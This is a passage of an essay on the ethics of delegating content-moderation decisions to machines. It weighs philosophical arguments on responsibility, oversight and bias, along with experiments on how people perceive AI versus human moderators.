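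Definitions cause more trouble. Jigsaw's staff wrote the definition of "toxic", but the trained model also treated words such as "Black" and "woman" as signs of toxicity, which nobody had decided it should do. Johnson (2025) reappraises Moor's paper in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* and argues that the prohibition can't be kept because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

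A defender of Moor could reply that Perspective didn't choose anything, since it never considered an alternative. That may be true, but it didn't help a Black woman whose comment disappeared. To satisfy the purpose of the prohibition, people therefore have to set the definitions, examine which standard the trained system actually applies, and be able to change that standard.

### The duty to moderate

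Some platforms may have duties they can't meet without machines. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that social media companies must moderate speech that wrongfully harms or endangers people, and derives this from duties that apply to everyone.

One is the duty to defend others when the burden is reasonable. If you can easily save a child drowning in a pond, you must. Likewise, a company that learns of a post inciting violence must take it down. But the duty to rescue the child doesn't oblige you to hire a team of lifeguards, so Howard thinks the duty to defend others supports little more than removing posts that people have reported.

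Howard justifies searching for such posts by appealing to a duty to avoid complicity. The owner of a parking garage who refuses to install proper lighting is complicit in the crimes that foreseeably happen there. A platform also provides a space where some people will foreseeably threaten and abuse others, so it must take reasonable steps to prevent this. The duty becomes stricter when the platform's recommendation system spreads a harmful post, because the company contributes more to the harm. Recommendations can even make innocent posts dangerous. One person's doubts about climate change do little damage, but a large number of such posts may, and Howard thinks the remedy could be to stop promoting them instead of removing them.

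These duties cover threats, incitement, hate speech and similar wrongs. They don't require a platform to remove consensual nudity, which may offend people without wronging them. Howard thinks Facebook may still exclude pornography, like spam, without violating its users' free speech. But a company that is merely permitted to remove something has a weaker excuse for its mistakes than one that must remove it to protect people.

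One objection to automated systems is that it is wrong to use them because they flag acceptable posts and miss violating ones. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Research Seminar* (2022), Howard argued in a talk that this objection is not decisive. His 2024 article doesn't address it and leaves bias in automated tools to a fuller theory, but its principles suggest part of an answer. The garage owner doesn't have to guarantee that no crime will occur, since only closing the garage could do that. Similarly, a platform that has taken reasonable steps is not complicit in the few violations its filter misses.

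This answer works less well for acceptable posts that the filter removes. A lifeguard who fails to reach one swimmer in time may be blameless, but one who keeps pulling out swimmers who are in no danger wrongs them. The filter in the first section's example flagged more than twice as many acceptable posts as violating ones. That would be tolerable if a flag only sent the post to a reviewer, but hard to defend if it removed the post and suspended the account. The objection from error therefore limits what a filter may do without a person, but doesn't rule out machine moderation.

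Delegating harm judgements to machines also spares people from having to look at the worst material. This is the strongest reason to delegate when a machine does the job slightly less well than a person.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise two objections to delegating moral decisions to machines. They wrote about autonomous weapons but meant their argument to apply to other machines too. Their first objection is that moral judgement can't be codified as a list of rules. It may require moral imagination, or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, and they think machines can't have these.

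In *Making Moral Machines* (2020), Formosa and Ryan answered a similar doubt by pointing out that nobody can write down the rules for playing Go like an expert either, yet programs learned to do it from examples. A machine can therefore sometimes do without a codified rule, but it may still learn the wrong thing, as Delphi's worst answers show.

Purves and colleagues' other objection applies even to a machine that always reaches the right verdict. We would be uneasy about sending a soldier who cares nothing for the people he kills, even if he obeyed every law of war. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons, so its decisions would always lack something that a good person's decisions have.

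This argument is more persuasive about killing than about filtering. When a filter removes a threat, the person threatened mainly needs it gone. The people who wrote the rule against threats can have the right reasons for it, and the filter can carry out the rule without sharing them. But those reasons may not cover a post they never imagined, and if the filter decides that case alone, nobody's moral reasons guide the decision. A platform can reduce this problem by having a person review unusual posts, if it can identify them.

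### Size as a choice

Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, argues that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. Supporters of automation often treat the number of posts as reason enough to automate, but he objects that platforms became so large because their owners wanted them to. If they can't moderate properly at that size, perhaps they should not have grown so much.

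Sewell, in *Should Social Media Companies Use Artificial Intelligence to Automate Content Moderation*, a 2023 Oxford student prize essay, replies that a platform's managers have duties to its owners, who want it to make money. That reply is poor on its own, because a chemical plant's managers also have duties to shareholders, and these don't entitle them to produce more waste than they can treat.

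Howard's garage suggests a better one. Closing every garage would hurt the public far more than the owners, and shrinking the large platforms would likewise deprive many people of a way to find an audience or organise a protest. The platforms would probably also have to shrink drastically. Bluesky, a much smaller network than Facebook, received about 2,600 posts a minute in 2025. Spending ten seconds on each would require about 433 reviewers working at any moment, or around 1,800 staff on 40-hour weeks. They would have no time to discuss a hard case or check the context.

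But Gillespie doesn't have to show that people could read everything. A company could use machines to find suspicious posts and still grow no larger than its reviewers can properly handle. The volume of posts is a good reason to automate the search, but a much weaker one to automate the final decision, which only a small share of posts reach.

### Better tools for censors

An improved filter could also do more harm if misused. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, accepts that platforms need automated moderation, and that current systems misjudge minorities' speech and miss hatred expressed in code. German far-right groups, for instance, have called refugees *Goldstück*, or "golden nugget". To catch such uses, a filter has to learn a group's coded vocabulary. But dissidents in Iran and China also rely on coded language, and the same filter would help their governments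 find them. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve these systems and to leave their flaws alone, and calls this a genuine moral dilemma.

One argument for making filters more accurate is that careless censors need accuracy less than responsible platforms do. A government that doesn't mind silencing innocent people can block every post with a suspicious word in it, whereas a platform that wants to protect both targets of abuse and harmless speakers needs a precise filter. Leaving filters flawed to hinder censors would therefore hurt responsible users more, along with people whose dialect a filter misreads. A filter also needs local knowledge, because one that can interpret posts from the German far right can't necessarily interpret posts from Iranian protesters.

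The reply only partly succeeds. Blocking every suspicious word misses dissidents who avoid those words, and better detection could catch them. A censor who downloads a model that applies a written policy also no longer has to retrain a hate speech filter, and can just write a different policy. Withholding improvements now seems unlikely to stop a determined government, since it can use a general language model. But a company can still refuse to run such a filter for a government, or to hand over the names of the people the filter flags.

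### Transferring authority without abdicating it

Moor noted that nobody can sue a computer. He feared that economic pressure would discourage people from asking how competent a machine was and why they were using it. Arthur Kuflik developed this concern in *Computers in Control* (1999), which asks when handing a decision to a computer is a rational transfer of authority and when it is an irresponsible abdication.

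Kuflik distinguished six senses of "responsible". A computer can be responsible for an outcome in the sense of causing it, as a storm can, without being answerable for it. He thought a person may reasonably defer to a more expert computer, as to a more expert doctor, but may not give up what he called background oversight. Somebody must check from time to time that the computer is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to take that authority back. He also warned that people who rely on a program for long enough may lose touch with the experience that went into its design.

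On this view, a library that installed a filter in 2001 could have transferred authority responsibly if it had been able to review the blocklist. But vendors kept their lists secret, so the library could revoke the filter's authority but had little information for deciding whether to. A newspaper that never revisited its threshold after Jigsaw retrained Perspective had also stopped overseeing the decision, perhaps without noticing.

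Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes an outcome and nobody is to blame. He limits this to tragic choices, where important obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody whatever she does. She can deceive herself that the choice was easy, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. If she passes it to another person, that person suffers instead, but a machine would not suffer. This helps only if we don't then insist that some person take the blame.

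One of his examples of the harm of delegating to people is the content moderator, who looks at terrible things so that others don't have to. But much of a moderator's distress comes from the images, not from a conflict of obligations. Deciding to remove a video of child abuse is not a tragic choice. A machine can spare the moderator from watching it while the company remains fully responsible for the result, so the example supports delegation but not a responsibility gap.

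Some moderation decisions may be tragic in Danaher's sense. A video of a massacre, for example, could be the only evidence of a war crime and also torment the victims' families. Most decisions are not tragic, and the removal of the Brazilian breast cancer post was simply a mistake. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for it. Danaher replies that choosing a good arbitrator can be blameless even if the arbitrator's ruling does some harm. That seems right for a platform that chose its filter carefully and faced a real dilemma, but it does not excuse a platform that uses a filter it knows to be bad at medical pictures.

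Danaher also discusses the worry that companies will use machines to disguise their own choices. Critics cite Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising categories that its algorithm had generated, although it controlled the algorithm and profited from the advertisements. He suggests that anyone who wants to delegate a tragic choice should first have to show publicly that it is one, though few filters would meet that requirement.

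### Whether to build moral machines at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins would avoid many of these problems by not building machines that make moral judgements. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they argue that the usual reasons for building them are unconvincing. Engineers prevent a lift door from crushing people by adding a sensor, not by giving the door moral reasoning. A machine also doesn't need moral reasoning just because it is used in a morally important situation, since even a toaster can burn someone. They would rather make machines safe and leave moral decisions to people.

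Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster, but think safety is not enough in three kinds of case: where doing nothing allows harm, where one person's safety conflicts with another's, and where safety conflicts with another value. For example, a robot nurse designed only for safety might force a patient to take medicine he had refused. Even in these cases, they recommend a moral machine only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, otherwise unsuitable, or too slow, as when a self-driving car is about to crash.

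Filters often face conflicts of this kind. Showing a picture of a breast cancer symptom may make some viewers uncomfortable, but hiding it may harm other people's health. A platform can usually leave a doubtful picture up, or hide it for an hour, until somebody has looked at it. By Formosa and Ryan's own test, then, most platforms need a filter that recognises possible moral conflicts, not one that resolves them. A livestreamed attack is an exception, because an hour's delay lets the video spread. Chatbots are another, because users expect an answer in seconds and developers could hardly have a person review every risky question about fireworks.

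The two sides also disagree about moral skill. People who leave judgements to machines may become worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan accept this danger but see it as a reason to limit how many moral tasks we hand over. A librarian who sees only the books that software has flagged gets less practice at judging books as a whole, and will then find it harder to notice the software's mistakes.

### What people accept

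Experiments on attitudes show which uses of machines people resent, but not whether delegation is right. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish deciding what is right from enforcing rules that somebody else has made. In their fifth experiment, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that could raise its profits by tolerating forced labour. Half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them, and the others that it needed someone to decide the standards. Participants then rated whether a human called Everett (0) or an AI called Evalu8 (100) would produce more ethical results.

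People were more open to AI enforcing the rules than setting them, with averages of 46.9 and 34.5 respectively. They didn't clearly prefer AI for enforcement, though, since 46.9 is too close to 50 to rule out an even split. When asked for their reasons, 35% of the enforcement group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the rule-setting group.

The four earlier experiments were more favourable to AI. Each participant read about only one enforcer, and those who read about an AI rated the company higher. For a bank, the ratings were 5.24 out of 7 with an AI and 4.21 with a human. But the scenarios emphasised that executives could profit by cheating, which makes a human enforcer look bad. Nyilasy and colleagues tried to test whether suspicion of human motives explained the difference by telling some participants that the enforcer had previously put profit before ethics.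 If it did, the AI's advantage should have shrunk, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. The researchers think people distrusted human motives too deeply for the information to change that, but the difference may have another cause.

None of these studies involved a filter. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) summarises mixed results from research on moderation itself. In several studies people preferred human moderators, often because they thought humans were better at recognising emotions. Other studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness or trust between human and automated moderators.

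Whether people accept a machine's judgement of harm may depend partly on how clear the case is. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people spent two days on what they believed was a new social network and saw a comment that was either clearly or ambiguously harassing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had moderated the comment, told others that users had, and gave the rest no source. Participants questioned the AI more than the other moderators only when the comment was ambiguous.

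In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users posts with randomly assigned moderation decisions, and attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision had a larger effect than who made it. A platform could therefore make its filter more popular by removing only what most users dislike, but this would not help an unpopular minority.

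People can also feel well informed when they aren't. *Common sense or censorship* describes an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants considered algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation, especially when nobody explained the removal. Sending them to the community guidelines made them trust the decision less and think its outcome less fair. A platform that measured only its users' impressions might conclude that it should explain less.

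In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) studied real decisions instead of attitudes, comparing how a commenting platform's AI, its professional moderators and 863 of its registered users judged the same uncivil comments. The users made 8,588 decisions and would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their choices were closer to the AI's than to those of the professionals, who were stricter. This undermines the assumption that a human moderator necessarily speaks for the community, but it isn't evidence that the AI was more accurate. The AI also decided only whether to publish a comment at once or hold it for review. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* explains that users often agreed that a comment was objectionable but didn't think it harmful enough to remove. A classifier trained only to recognise objectionable comments will not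 make that second judgement.

### Reasons, clear rules and a human appeal

Sewell proposes three conditions for automated moderation: users should get reasons for a decision, the rules should be clear in advance, and users should be able to appeal to a human. He bases them on the idea that moderation is a kind of punishment, and that punishing people respectfully means reasoning with them. Howard thinks removing a post is defence, not punishment. The conditions apply either way, because someone wrongly stopped at a door by a guard is also owed an explanation and a chance to object.

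The library filters of 2002 did badly on reasons and clarity, since a blocked reader learned at most the name of a category and couldn't inspect the blocklist. They seemed to do better on appeal, because a librarian could unblock a page, but many readers were too embarrassed to ask. Libraries could have let readers ask anonymously, using a request form that would have cost almost nothing.

A model that applies a written policy can do much better because the operator can publish the exact text that the filter uses, which was impossible with a nudity classifier. But Sewell also requires rules that don't change constantly, and an operator who can edit a policy in a minute may change it every week. Operators could address this by dating each version and judging a post by the version in force when its author published it.

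The model also supplies reasons. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which explanations of removals helped to guide users' behaviour whether a person or a bot had written them. For an appeal, however, the reasons must also be the real ones. If a model removed a post because of its dialect but cited a rule about insults, the author would argue in her appeal about the insult instead of the dialect.

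The operator has to let people appeal to a human reviewer, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of platforms. Danaher cites studies showing that people tend to defer to machines' recommendations to save effort, so a reviewer who first reads the model's fluent explanation may accept it without question. Reviewers should probably decide before they read the explanation.

Sewell argues that a platform may use AI even if it fails all three conditions, because protecting other users is more important and the burden should fall on the people who broke the rules. His argument depends on the filter flagging only those people. Where violations are rare, most of the people it flags may have done nothing wrong, and they most need reasons and an appeal. His conclusion is reasonable for copies of known child abuse images, where mistakes are rare and delay does serious harm, but not for rude comments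 or pictures of breasts, which a platform can leave up until somebody has time to look.
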